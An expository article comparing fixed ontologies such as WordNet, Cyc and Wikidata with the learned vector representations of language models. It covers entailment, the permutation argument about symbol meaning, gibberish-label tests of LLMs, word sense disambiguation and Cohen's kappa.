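# Fixed ontologies and learned representations of knowledge: ambiguity, time, new vocabulary and trust

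## What ontologies and learned representations store

In computer science, an ontology is an explicit list of the kinds of things and relations that a knowledge store can represent, with rules that connect them. The word comes from the branch of philosophy that studies what exists. Researchers in artificial intelligence borrowed it in the 1980s for the decisions somebody has to make before a program can hold facts about cities or diseases, such as what counts as a city, what relations a city can have, and what follows from being one. In a widely cited 1993 definition, Tom Gruber called an ontology a specification of a conceptualization.

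A language model has no such list. It is a neural network trained to predict text, and what it has learned about cities is stored in billions of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody wrote down its categories, and they are hard to read from those numbers. Ontologies and language models both have to handle words with several meanings, facts that go out of date, new names, and sources that disagree. Critics of ontologies argue that learned vectors can handle these problems and a fixed vocabulary cannot. Judging that argument requires knowing what each kind of system stores.

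### One sentence, stored twice

Take the sentence "The capital of Chile is Santiago." A store with an ontology holds it as a triple, a statement made of a subject, a relation and an object. In Wikidata, a free knowledge base that volunteers edit, the triple looks like this:

| | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Q298 | P36 | Q2887 |
| English label | Chile | capital | Santiago |

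The software works with the codes in the upper row. Each is an identifier for one thing or one relation in the store. The lower row holds labels, strings that people attached so that other people can read the triple. The same three codes have labels in Spanish and Japanese. A large set of such triples makes a knowledge graph. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a graph whose nodes represent entities and whose edges represent relations between them, and adds that researchers still argue over the definition.

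A language model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token corresponds to one row of a large table, and the row is a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vector for "Santiago" might begin 0.12, −0.87, 0.05 (these values are invented, but real ones look no more meaningful). Dozens of layers of arithmetic then change the vectors, and each layer adds information from earlier positions to the vector at each position. By the end, the vector at "Santiago" also contains some information from "capital" and "Chile".

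Those vectors last only as long as the computation, but the weights, which are the numbers in the table and in the layers, persist. We infer that the weights hold the fact from the model's behaviour, because it gives "Santiago" a high probability after the words "The capital of Chile is". An editor can find the triple and correct or delete it, but the weights contain no such record, and those that help to produce "Santiago" here also help to produce many other outputs.

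### Classes, rules and missing facts

Triples about particular things need a schema, the part of an ontology that declares the classes and relations. A class is a kind of thing, such as city or country. An individual such as Santiago can be an instance of a class, and a class can be a subclass of a wider one. According to *WiDiff* (2026), a study of Wikidata's edit history, Wikidata stores both individuals and classes as "items", with codes that start with Q, and relations as "properties", with codes that start with P.

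The schema lets a program add facts that nobody entered. Hogan and colleagues give a simple case. The graph holds the statement that Santiago is the capital of Chile, and an ontology supplies the rule that all capitals are cities. A reasoner, the program that applies such rules, concludes that Santiago is a city. In general form:

(x, instance of, C) and (C, subclass of, D) together give (x, instance of, D).

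The same kind of inference can be applied again. If city is a subclass of human settlement, then Santiago is also a human settlement. *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets the standards in this area, defines this logical relation as entailment. One graph entails another when every possible arrangement of the world that makes the first true also makes the second true. This is a strong guarantee, but the conclusion can still be false if the rule is false. Vaduz, the capital of Liechtenstein, has about 6,000 inhabitants, and most visitors would call it a town, but a reasoner applying the rule that every capital is a city will classify it as a city. Either the rule is false, or "city" has a wider meaning in this ontology than in conversation.

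Many databases treat a missing entry as a "no", so if an airline's timetable lists no flight at nine, there is no flight at nine. Ontologies for the web generally follow the open-world assumption, under which a statement that nobody entered and no rule supplies is unknown rather than false. Hogan and colleagues imagine a tourist board whose graph has no start time for a food truck festival. The festival will have a start time, but the edge for it is missing from the graph. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, hold that any trustworthy reasoner must distinguish being unable to conclude P from being able to conclude that P is false.

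The open-world assumption suits a web to which anyone can add, because a new triple never overturns a conclusion that a reasoner has drawn from the old ones. But if a graph lists two children for a woman, a program cannot infer that she had exactly two. It can conclude that a statement is false only if somebody has stated the negative or supplied a rule that implies it, such as that nothing is both a city and a person.

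### WordNet, Cyc, the web standards and Wikidata

WordNet lists the meanings of English words. The psychologist George Miller and his group at Princeton started it in the 1980s. Its basic unit is the synset, a set of synonyms for one meaning, with a short definition. "Car" and "automobile" belong to the same synset. Version 3.0 has 117,659 synsets, 155,287 distinct strings and 206,941 word-sense pairs, according to openSUSE's copy of the *wnstats* manual page. There are more pairs than strings because many strings belong to several synsets. Princeton has released little since version 3.0 came out in 2006. Open English Wordnet, an open-source successor, now has 120,564 synsets and 153,888 entries.

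To give Cyc common sense, Douglas Lenat had people write down in formal logic, starting in 1984, the things that everybody knows and encyclopedias leave out, such as that nobody can be in two places at once. By 2017 Cyc had about 1.5 million terms. Yuxi Liu, in an essay excerpted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), writes that it had roughly 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to build. Lenat had predicted that Cyc would learn by reading once it held enough knowledge, and Liu judges the project a failure because this breakthrough never came.

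The Semantic Web was a plan to make web pages readable by machines. Tim Berners-Lee, James Hendler and Ora Lassila described it in *Scientific American* in 2001, using the example of software agents that compare clinics and book a mother's physical therapy. Sceptics doubted, among other things, that publishers would describe their own pages honestly. W3C supplied the languages for the plan. The Resource Description Framework (RDF) gives triples a common format and uses web-style addresses, called IRIs, as identifiers. The Web Ontology Language (OWL), which dates from 2004, adds richer rules, for example that two classes share no members or that a relation holds at most once. RDF is still under development. Version 1.2, which reached the candidate stage in April 2026, lets one triple refer to another.

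Wikidata opened in October 2012 to hold data that the language editions of Wikipedia could share. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (Zhao and Takeda, 2025) calls it the largest open knowledge graph on the web. In October 2026 it had more than 123 million entities. *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026) counts 1.62 billion statements at the start of 2025, about a fifth of which had extra details called qualifiers.

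Semantic Web technologies are still widely used, although they are less fashionable than they were. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, describe a boom in Semantic Web research between 2000 and 2010 that standard histories of artificial intelligence leave out. Hogan, Lassila and Hendler, in *Unrethinking the Semantic Web* (2026), point to biomedicine, where hundreds of interoperable ontologies supply standard terms for diseases, drugs, genes and phenotypes, and support clinical trials and diagnosis. Most websites now embed metadata in JSON-LD, a way of writing RDF, and Google's search results draw on a shared vocabulary called schema.org. Samsung runs an RDF store on every Galaxy S25 phone.

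Lassila and Hendler co-wrote the 2001 article, so they are hardly neutral, but usage on this scale is easy to check. That usage still falls short of what the article promised. For example, a web page may use a shared vocabulary to mark a date as the start of a concert, but usually no reasoner processes the markup.

### Identifiers are not words

Modern ontologies represent things with identifiers, so the common objection that words are too ambiguous to reason with does not apply to them. If someone replaced Q2887, Wikidata's identifier for Santiago, with X17 in every triple, a reasoner would draw the same conclusions about the city. Two Wikidata items have the English label "Elvis Presley": Q303 is the singer and Q610926 is his album of that name. The shared label causes no confusion inside the store, because each statement is attached to an identifier. Lenat and Marcus make the same point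 with the word "pen". Writing pens are smaller than penitentiaries, and that fact does not depend on the English word that can name either.

Strings are still needed to find the right code. A search engine has to match the typed name "Elvis Presley" to a code, and a program that reads a newspaper has to do the same for the names in it, a task called entity linking. Editors who add statements to Wikidata choose an item by reading its label and description, which is why Wikidata requires every combination of the two to be unique. Apart from a few built-in identifiers, W3C leaves it to others to settle what an IRI refers to, and how far an ontology's rules can settle this without the labels is disputed.

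Unlike an ontology, a language model has no identifier for a city separate from the city's name, because its input is strings.

### How training produces embeddings

An embedding is a vector that stands for a word, a passage or a thing. It adds information that the vectors in a local representation lack. Ferrone and Zanzotto (2017), in *Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing*, illustrate a local representation with a vocabulary of six symbols. Each symbol has its own position, so "mouse" becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), "cat" becomes (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and so on. Every symbol is equally far from every other, so the distances don't show which symbols are related, just as the order of the identifiers Q298 and Q2887 doesn't show anything about the things they identify.

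In a distributed representation, several numbers together represent each symbol, and each number helps represent many symbols. Ferrone and Zanzotto's toy example counts a word's vowels, consonants and non-letter characters, so "mouse" is (3, 2, 0), "cat" is (1, 2, 0) and "a" is (1, 0, 0). "Mouse" is now closer to "cat" (a distance of 2) than to "a" (about 2.8), so the vectors record a similarity, though only in the kinds of characters the words contain. They are also shorter. However, Ferrone and Zanzotto note that distributed vectors are harder to interpret and that there is no clear model for composing them into larger structures.

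In practice nobody picks the properties by hand. Word2vec, a system that Google researchers released in 2013, starts with random numbers and works through a large body of text. For each word w and each neighbour c, it adjusts the vectors so as to increase

log σ(v_w · u_c) + Σ log σ(−v_w · u_n),

where v_w is the vector for the word, u_c is the vector for its neighbour, the sum runs over a few words n drawn at random, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first term pulls a word towards the company it keeps. The second pushes it away from words picked by chance. After enough text, words that occur in similar surroundings have similar vectors, and "Santiago" tends to end up near "Lima". These embeddings are static: each string has one vector wherever it occurs, so Santiago in Chile and Santiago de Compostela in Spain have to share.

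A language model is trained differently. It reads a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and incurs a loss of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Calculus then gives the direction to adjust each weight to reduce the loss. These adjustments change both the table of token vectors, which still holds one vector per token regardless of context, and the layers that mix information between positions. The layers produce contextual embeddings, so "Santiago" gets one vector after "The capital of Chile is" and another after "The pilgrims walked to". The model learns to separate the two places without being given labels for them, because doing so makes the next word easier to predict and lowers the loss.

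### Three grounds for calling a limit fundamental

The complaint that ontologies are "fundamentally" limited can mean several things, and what one should do about it depends on which.

A limit may follow from the formalism itself, in which case no amount of effort removes it. The clearest example is the difficulty of inference in an expressive logic. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every set of premises in first-order logic, whether a given conclusion follows. In practice, according to Lenat and Marcus, inference is much too slow in a logic that can express anything people say in English, so most systems settle for something weaker, such as a knowledge graph. They also report that Cyc reasons in a still richer logic in real time. Both claims can be true because Cyc has many specialised modules that deal quickly with common patterns. These modules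 speed up many questions, but the theorem still applies.

Some formal limits are easy to work around. An RDF relation joins exactly two things, so a flight from Santiago to Arica with a particular airline does not fit into one triple. The usual remedy is to give the flight its own identifier and link the origin, destination and airline to it.

Ontologies are also limited because the people who build them disagree, make mistakes and run out of time. Better logic won't settle whether Vaduz is a city, for example. Zhao and Takeda found classification errors, over-general subclass links and redundant links in parts of Wikidata, and they attribute the inconsistency to its relatively loose editorial policy. A wrong subclass link does more damage than a wrong birthday because it introduces an error into every inference that uses it. Zhao and Takeda built a tool for inspecting the links around any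 item, but people still have to use it. Learned systems have a similar problem because they train on text that contains people's disagreements and errors.

Finally, a limit may come from one design and disappear when that design is replaced, even if it looked permanent for years. Wikidata's query service ran on an engine called Blazegraph, which has had no major update since 2015. Bluerasberry (2026), in *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges*, writes that Wikidata turned away users and large projects for a decade because the infrastructure could not support them. In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation finished splitting the queryable graph in two, moving records of scholarly articles, about a third of the content, into a separate graph. Bluerasberry discloses helping to develop a tool that the split affected. That tool now runs on the whole, unsplit graph using a newer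 engine called QLever, so the limit did not come from storing knowledge as triples. The Foundation chose the same engine in June 2026 and aims to move all queries to it by the middle of 2027. Static embeddings also had a limit that came from their design, because they gave each string only one vector, and contextual models removed it.

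## What the name of a symbol contributes to its meaning

A reasoner draws the same conclusions whatever codes it uses, so something other than the code must connect Wikidata's item Q144 with dogs. The connection may come from the rules and facts that mention Q144, or from its label and description, which only people read. Logicians have worked out how far the rules alone can determine what a symbol means.

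### How axioms constrain meaning

In formal logic, a symbol such as Dog means nothing until an interpretation gives it a meaning. An interpretation starts with a set of things, called the domain. It assigns one member of the domain to each name, a set of members to each class, and a set of pairs to each relation. Every sentence is then true or false under that interpretation. People who build an ontology write axioms, which are sentences they intend to be true. The axioms rule out every interpretation that makes any of them false.

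Take three axioms about animals:

- Every dog is a mammal: ∀x (Dog(x) → Mammal(x))
- Every cat is a mammal: ∀x (Cat(x) → Mammal(x))
- Nothing is both a dog and a cat: ∀x ¬(Dog(x) ∧ Cat(x))

Suppose the domain contains two dogs called Rex and Fido, a cat called Tom, and a trout. Here are some ways to interpret the symbols, including one that uses whole numbers as the domain instead:

| Dog | Cat | Mammal | All axioms true? |
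|---|---|---|---|
| Rex, Fido | Tom | Rex, Fido, Tom | Yes |
| Tom | Rex, Fido | Rex, Fido, Tom | Yes |
| odd numbers | even numbers | all whole numbers | Yes |
| Rex, the trout | Tom | Rex, Fido, Tom | No |

The axioms exclude the bottom row, because the trout is in Dog but not in Mammal. They still allow the row in which Dog stands for cats and Cat for dogs. Swapping the two words throughout gives the same three axioms, so the axioms can't distinguish the two classes.

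Adding axioms that dogs bark and cats don't does not rule out the swap, because Barks is also a symbol that can be reinterpreted. If Barks stands for the things that bark, the swap fails, since Tom is in Dog and has never barked. But if Barks stands for the things that meow, the swapped interpretation satisfies all the axioms again.

### The permutation argument

The same trick works on any ontology. Let I be an interpretation that makes the axioms true, and let π be a permutation of its domain, which means a reshuffling that sends each member to a member, leaves none out and never sends two to the same place. Define a new interpretation I′ as follows:

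- If a name stands for d under I, it stands for π(d) under I′.
- If a class or relation holds of (d₁, …, dₙ) under I, it holds of (π(d₁), …, π(dₙ)) under I′.

Every sentence then has the same truth value under I′ as under I. A simple sentence such as "Rex is a dog" keeps its truth value because I′ applies π to both the referent of "Rex" and the members of the class "dog". The truth of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth of its parts. "Every" and "some" range over the whole domain, which π only rearranges.

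For example, let π swap Santiago and Lima and leave everything else unchanged. Q2887, Wikidata's code for Santiago, now stands for Lima, and the relation P36, "capital", now pairs Chile with Lima and Peru with Santiago. The triple Q298 (Chile), P36, Q2887 is still true, and so is every other true statement in the store. Adding axioms can't rule out this reinterpretation, since the proof covers any number of sentences of any length. Axioms fix meaning at most up to isomorphism, so they can fix the pattern of relations but not the things that stand in it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the argument famous in 1981 by constructing an interpretation of English in which "cat" refers to cherries in some circumstances and all sentences keep their truth values.

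In *Towards A Model Theory for Distributed Representations*, Guha (2015) draws on his work on Cyc and schema.org and describes a knowledge base about American history that contains the symbol AbrahamLincoln. The person who wrote it means the sixteenth president, but interpretations that map the symbol to flying cars or real numbers may also satisfy the axioms. These interpretations don't harm inference, because entailment already requires a conclusion to be true under every interpretation that satisfies the axioms.

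People mostly rely on a symbol's label and description to settle what the axioms leave open about its meaning. If an editor swapped the labels and descriptions of Wikidata's Q144 (dog) and Q146 (house cat), people would read many true statements about dogs as false statements about cats.

### McDermott's warning about suggestive names

"Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", a 1976 paper by the AI researcher Drew McDermott, accused his colleagues of fooling themselves with names. McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND is begging the question, and that he should call it G0034 and see whether he can still convince anybody that it implements some part of understanding. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces the passage.

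McDermott applied the test to semantic networks, the ancestors of today's knowledge graphs. One network represented the fact that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). When STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the statement, in his words, "looks much more dubious". Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further in *Truly Part of You*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, by replacing every name. He writes that nobody can then tell whether G1071(G1072,G1073) is about happiness or hamburgers, and that the deleted names "don't grow back".

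A network of one or two links fails the test, because it supports hardly any inferences and owes nearly all its apparent content to the reader's English. The result is less clear for a graph with more than a billion statements, such as Wikidata. If somebody deleted every label in Wikidata but left the numbers and dates, a patient analyst would notice a relation whose values are pairs of numbers, one never beyond 90 and the other never beyond 180, and would guess that these were coordinates. With a map, the analyst could then name many of the cities. In an exchange on W3C's RDF mailing list, which Loughborough (2001) quotes, David Allsopp accepted that many examples might let people sort unknown symbols into tentative categories, but denied that this would ever reveal what the symbols mean. He is right if people have only the examples, but the analyst can name the cities because the map provides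 information from outside the graph.

### Are ontology symbols English words in disguise?

Builders of ontologies usually answer McDermott by saying that their symbols only look like English. Sergei Nirenburg, who built ontologies for machine translation, defended a version of this answer in "What's in a symbol", a dialogue with Yorick Wilks published in 2001. In his view, the symbols belong to an artificial language. Their English-looking names help developers, but their content comes from their definitions, their links to other symbols and the way programs use them.

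Wilks (2008), in *The Semantic Web*, argues that every formalism is "parasitic" on natural language, because without language it could not exist and people could not interpret it. He traces the standard view to John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who founded much of the logical approach to AI. On that view, a predicate is a formal object that has lost the English word's ambiguity, vagueness and ability to acquire new senses. Wilks thought this was self-deception, and predicates often differ from the words they resemble only by being in capitals.

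The permutation argument supports Wilks's claim that people need ordinary language to explain what an ontology's symbols mean, because definitions and links inside the ontology fix only how the symbols relate to each other. But it doesn't follow that the symbols inherit the ambiguity of the words. People can specify in plain English that DOG covers domestic dogs and excludes wolves and contemptible men, which makes the symbol less ambiguous than the word "dog".

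In practice, ontologies inherit a good deal from natural language. Guha writes that most axioms in knowledge bases are transliterations of things people say, and that they keep many of its characteristics despite their authors' best efforts. His experience with Cyc and schema.org showed him that even "person" has a wide range of meanings. Schema.org's own definition of the class Person covers people who are "alive, dead, undead, or fictional". The definition has to include these words because no axiom in the vocabulary determines whether a fictional character such as Hamlet is a Person.

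Karen Spärck Jones, a pioneer of information retrieval, doubted that general content could be recoded at all. Wilks reports her example from an auction catalogue: "A Charles II parcel-gilt cagework cup, circa 1670." She asked what a formalism could capture beyond the fact that the object is a cup. Wilks calls this a powerful argument but thinks the example may be a special case, since dictionaries and translations often express content in other words. Spärck Jones seems to have accepted that technical ontologies might work in a field such as medicine. Hirst similarly argues in *Ontology and the Lexicon* that a list of words is not an ontology but can help in building one, especially in a technical domain, because word senses are enough like concepts.

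Wilks's remedy was to derive ontologies from large bodies of text. Wilks and Brewster (2009), in *Natural Language Processing as a Foundation of the Semantic Web*, argue that an ontology's terms are sound as long as they rest on evidence of how people use the words. Such evidence gives an editor a reason to prefer one classification to another, but it does not answer the permutation argument. A record of which words occur together is one more pattern, and its connection to actual dogs and cities comes from the lives of the people who wrote the text.

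### How data and use narrow the interpretations

The best reply in defense of ontologies is that nobody uses axioms alone. In the Santiago and Lima example, the new interpretation works only because every relation can change along with the cities. Suppose instead that "coordinates" always means the position a satellite receiver would show. The store lists Q2887 at a latitude of about 33 degrees south, and Lima is at 12 degrees south, so Q2887 can't be Lima. Once the relations have fixed meanings, the only possible reshufflings are those that leave every relation unchanged. A sparse graph may allow many of these, as the three axioms about dogs and cats did, but in a dense graph a well-described city or person can be swapped with very few others, if any. So only some symbols need their meanings fixed by the world, and the axioms and data can then do much to determine the rest.

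Putnam answered that any explanation of how "coordinates" connects with positions on the Earth consists of more sentences, which can be reinterpreted too. His critics replied that the connection doesn't depend on the explanation. A hospital analyser that records its readings under the code for blood potassium connects that code with potassium, whether or not anyone has described the connection. If a technician swapped the labels for potassium and sodium, doctors would be misled, but the analyser would still record potassium readings under the same code.

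Sowa (2000), in *Ontology, Metadata, and Semiotics*, argues that meaningless metadata cannot give meaning to meaningless data, and that meaning comes from the physical world and the agents who use signs in it. He describes a system that answered "Wyoming" when someone asked for the largest state in the US, because it had applied its greater-than operator to the states' names and picked the last in alphabetical order. The label "largest" was clear to the person asking, but the program did not use it to compare the states' sizes.

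The people or programs exchanging a symbol must also use it in the same way. Burgess (2026) notes in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* that a small vocabulary can carry very precise meanings, but the receiver may misunderstand it unless both sides have calibrated their interpretations to the same version. A hospital and its laboratory can do this, but it is much harder across the whole web, where publishers who have never met have their own ideas of what the same label covers.

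### Language models and gibberish labels

A reasoner passes McDermott's test trivially. Mai, Chu and Paulheim (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Adapt to Domains?*, gave language models a similar test. They took three domains from Open English Wordnet: sweets (244 concepts), football (937) and musical instruments (1,366). They replaced each domain's words with invented strings, using the same string every time a word occurred, including in definitions. "Macaron" became "twiglomptoroa", and its definition changed from "a sweet meringue-based confection" to "a becsverdecoroa meringue-based becsverdecoroal". Words from outside the domain, such as "egg white", stayed in English.

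In the main task, a model received two concepts with their definitions and had to decide whether one was a subclass of the other. The relations are identical in both versions, so a model that worked only from relations should do equally well on each. The F1 scores below are for sweets. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

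| Model | English words | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.945 | 0.566 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.940 | 0.446 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.898 | 0.621 |
| LLaMa2-13B | 0.750 | 0.444 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.598 | 0.574 |

Averaged over "true" and "false" cases, GPT-3.5 found 94% of the right answers in English and 54% in gibberish, where guessing would give 50%. Falcon-40B's score fell little because it was already low in English. In a second task, extracting relations from a definition, most models' scores fell by roughly half, but GPT-4's fell only from 0.251 to 0.207.

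Mai and colleagues conclude that untrained models rely on word meanings they already know and do not reason over the relations between concepts. The results clearly support the first claim. The second is harder to accept in full, because the gibberish version also removes information. The test includes indirect subclass links, so the definitions of A and B may not mention the class that connects them. An English reader can fill that gap from general knowledge, but with gibberish even a perfect reasoner sometimes could not. The definitions also don't always agree with the answer key. For example, WordNet defines a toffee apple as an apple covered with a candy-like substance but doesn't class it as an apple.

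Further training recovered much of the loss. Mai and colleagues fine-tuned Zephyr-7B on half of the gibberish music concepts and tested it on the rest, and its score rose from 0.479 to 0.839. The same model trained and tested on the English version reached 0.940. Training on one gibberish domain usually improved performance on another by 14% to 32%, although training on music did not help with sweets. Mai and colleagues interpret this transfer as a sign of emerging reasoning. Some of the improvement may instead come from the models becoming more likely to answer "true", since they found more of the true links after the transfer but were less precise.

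These models all predate the ones trained to reason at length before answering, so we can't infer from their scores how a current model would handle an invented word such as "twiglomptoroa". The practical lesson for ontologies is more likely to last. A language model gets a lot of information from labels that add nothing for an automated reasoner, and it loses that information when an organisation gives it a schema full of opaque codes.

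### Do vectors learned from text have the same problem?

Guha tried to connect logic and vectors by changing what an interpretation is. In his version, each name stands for a point in a high-dimensional space and each relation stands for a direction. "Santiago is the capital of Chile" is true if the step from Chile to Santiago, measured in the dimensions that matter for capitals, points in the "capital" direction. The ordinary rules of inference remain sound, but the true statements still don't determine which point each name stands for, since rotating or stretching the whole space keeps them all true.

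Guha reduces that freedom by preferring interpretations that place similar things close together. This lets a program guess facts nobody entered, because things of the same kind tend to share properties, though the guesses can be wrong. It also lets a vague word refer to a cloud of points instead of one. However, the axioms don't supply the measure of similarity, so it has to come from another source.

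In a language model, text supplies a symbol's meaning. The word2vec objective depends only on products of vectors, so rotating all the vectors together doesn't affect it and is as harmless as renumbering the items in Wikidata. A deeper worry is that the program receives tokens as arbitrary numbers, and nothing in those numbers connects "dog" or "cat" with an animal. If someone consistently exchanged the numbers for the two words throughout the training text, training could produce the same network with two rows of its vector table exchanged.

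Emily Bender and Alexander Koller dramatised this in 2020 with an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to predict the messages passing between two people. It has never seen the things they write about, so, they argued, it cannot learn what the messages mean. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, prove a related limit. Let M be what a speaker means, U the utterance and C the context. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains after reading the utterance is

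H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U),

where H(M | U, C) is the ambiguity that remains even in context, and I(M; C | U) is what context alone can resolve. The larger this total, the lower the ceiling on how often any system can recover the meaning from the utterance. Mandarin speakers often leave out pronouns, for instance. If a sentence that just means "ate" leaves four possible eaters equally likely, no representation of the sentence can identify the right one more than a quarter of the time, however much text went into training it.

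This limit is real, but it differs from the permutation problem. It applies equally to a person who reads the sentence without its context, and it weakens when the prompt includes the earlier conversation. The proof also assumes that the system has the best possible decoder from vectors to meanings, whereas the octopus's difficulty is that it has no such decoder.

The best argument that a word can refer to things its user can't recognise comes from Putnam. He pointed out in the 1970s that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell them apart. A model's "elm" comes from the same community's use of the word. If that history is enough for Putnam's word to refer to elms, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be enough for a model's, or for an identifier in an ontology whose editors can identify elms. But reference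 in this sense requires little of the user, so it doesn't show that the model can tell an elm from a beech, which Putnam couldn't do either.

Rapaport (2007) defends the stronger claim that relations among symbols can be enough for understanding language. His main example is Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and learned to link words spelled into her hand with her other experiences. According to the related paper *What Did You Mean by That?*, meaning becomes a matter of relations within a system once the system includes the interpretations of its symbols as further symbols. Keller's case only partly supports this, because she felt water while her teacher spelled the word, so her inner symbols for water had a cause outside language.

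Few leading models now learn from text alone. Many also learn from images, and Cheng and Cotterell point out that training on human preferences adds a signal that raw text lacks, about whether communication succeeded. Images connect the word "dog" to how dogs look, much as the hospital analyser connects a code to potassium. They show less of what "mortgage" or "Tuesday" means, so for such words a model has to rely on how others use them, as people largely do.

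## Word senses in a fixed inventory

An ontology can give each meaning of a word its own identifier, but text contains only the words. Before a program can connect a sentence to WordNet, it has to pick one of the senses that WordNet lists for each word. Researchers have worked on this task, word sense disambiguation, since the 1950s. It is the most direct test of how well a fixed list of meanings, or sense inventory, fits the way people use words.

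### One word, three senses

Take a news report of a court ruling, according to which there was "no evidence the jury was driven by passion". The program starts with the target word and its part of speech, here the noun "evidence". It looks the noun up in WordNet and finds three senses:

| Sense | Definition (shortened) | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | your basis for belief or disbelief | the evidence that smoking causes cancer |
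| 2 | an indication that makes something evident | trembling as evidence of fear |
| 3 | in law, the means of proving or disproving an alleged fact at trial | the evidence against the defendant |

The program chooses a sense for a word, and a scorer compares the choice with the label human readers have already given that word. Accuracy is the share of choices that match.

Three professional lexicographers labelled this sentence for *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026). Two chose sense 1, one of them because nobody was presenting this evidence at a trial. The third chose sense 3 because the context is a court ruling. Both reasons are good, but sense 1 became the label by majority vote, so a program that chose sense 3 would lose a point. Most people who read the report will understand the sentence without deciding between the two senses.

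### Kilgarriff's argument

The linguist Adam Kilgarriff thought the problem was the idea of a word sense. *I don't believe in word senses* (Kilgarriff, 2008), first published in 1997, takes its title from a remark by the lexicographer Sue Atkins.

One test for whether a word has separate meanings is to use it once to cover two cases. "Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes" can be about two fish or two medieval weapons, but not one of each, so "pike" is ambiguous. "Tom raised his hand and so did Dick" can be true if Tom raised his left hand and Dick his right, so "hand" has one general meaning that covers both. The test works best on words that people already agree about. Informants can give conflicting answers about whether "Ellen bought some beans and so did Harry" could mean that she bought plants and he bought food. Kilgarriff found little evidence that tests of this kind help where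 intuitions are unclear.

He looked instead at how lexicographers work. They collect hundreds of occurrences of a word from a large body of text, sort them into clusters of similar uses, and write a definition based on what the uses in each cluster have in common. On this account, the occurrences are the basic facts, and a sense is an abstraction from a cluster of them. How finely lexicographers divide the clusters depends on who will use the dictionary and how many pages it has. Publishers also need a list of separate meanings, because people buy dictionaries partly to settle arguments.

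His main example is "handbag". In about 97% of the 715 examples in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, the word meant an ordinary bag. In many of the others the handbag was a weapon, often Margaret Thatcher's, and a football manager called a scuffle between players "handbags at 10 paces". Music journalists used the word for a kind of dance music, after the women who danced round their handbags at discos. A general dictionary can leave these uses out because they are rare or readers can work them out, but a dictionary of 1990s music journalism would need to include the dance music sense.

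Kilgarriff concluded that word senses exist only relative to a task, so no single list will suit every program. After more than 30 years of writing and editing dictionary definitions, Hanks raised a similar doubt in *Do Word Meanings Exist?*, writing that if senses don't exist, there is not much point in trying to disambiguate them.

Kilgarriff's argument is strong against using WordNet as an inventory for every purpose, as many researchers have done. It is much weaker against ontologies in general, because people usually build an ontology for some purpose, and Kilgarriff held that a purpose makes some distinctions worth drawing. A hospital's ontology, for example, can separate a cold (the illness) from cold (the temperature) and ignore cold wars and cold calls. Kilgarriff also accepted that almost anyone reading a sentence about a pike has a reason to separate the fish from the weapon.

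### Merging senses until people agree

If WordNet's senses are too fine for people to apply consistently, they can be merged. In *OntoNotes*, Hovy, Marcus and colleagues (2006) did this for common English verbs and nouns. A linguist sorted a word's WordNet senses into groups, and two people then used the groups to label 50 sentences. If they agreed on fewer than 90%, the linguist revised the groups. Once agreement reached 90%, the team linked each group to a node in Omega, a large ontology.

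WordNet 2.1 had 22 senses of the verb "drive". Here are four of the groups that the linguists made from them:

| Group | Uses that WordNet lists separately |
|---|---|
| operating or travelling in a vehicle | drive a truck, drive to school, drive a taxi |
| forcing someone or something to a position or stance | drive back invaders, drive a nail, drive someone mad |
| exerting energy on behalf of something | passion drives her, he is driving away at his thesis |
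| making an object move fast by striking it | drive a golf ball, drive a ball into the outfield |

Annotators worked at least three times as fast with groups like these. Hovy and colleagues also report that a program trained on grouped senses reached 86.3% accuracy on verbs, 10% higher than the same researchers had achieved with ungrouped senses.

The 90% agreement is partly a result of the procedure, since the linguist kept changing the groups until people agreed. Annotators can also agree on the wrong label. Yu, Wu and Hovy (2008), in another *OntoNotes* paper, used a disambiguation program to pick out labels on which the annotators might have made the same mistake. Merging senses also discards information. Driving a nail and driving someone mad are in the same group, so the group alone doesn't let a program infer that somebody used a hammer. That inference needs a finer inventory than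 a search engine might, as we would expect from Kilgarriff's argument.

### Correcting agreement for chance

A raw agreement figure is hard to interpret, because two people who label at random will sometimes match. Kappa, a measure that Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the agreement observed and p_e is the agreement we would expect by chance. Kappa is 1 if people always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance predicts.

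Suppose two readers each label the same 100 occurrences of "pike":

| | Reader B: fish | Reader B: weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A: fish | 70 | 10 |
| Reader A: weapon | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 occurrences, so p_o is 0.80. Each reader chose "fish" 80 times. If they had chosen independently at that rate, both would have chosen "fish" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and "weapon" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so p_e is 0.68. Kappa is therefore 0.12 / 0.32, or 0.375. If each reader had used the two labels equally often, p_e would have been 0.5, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. Fleiss's kappa measures agreement among three or more readers in a similar way.

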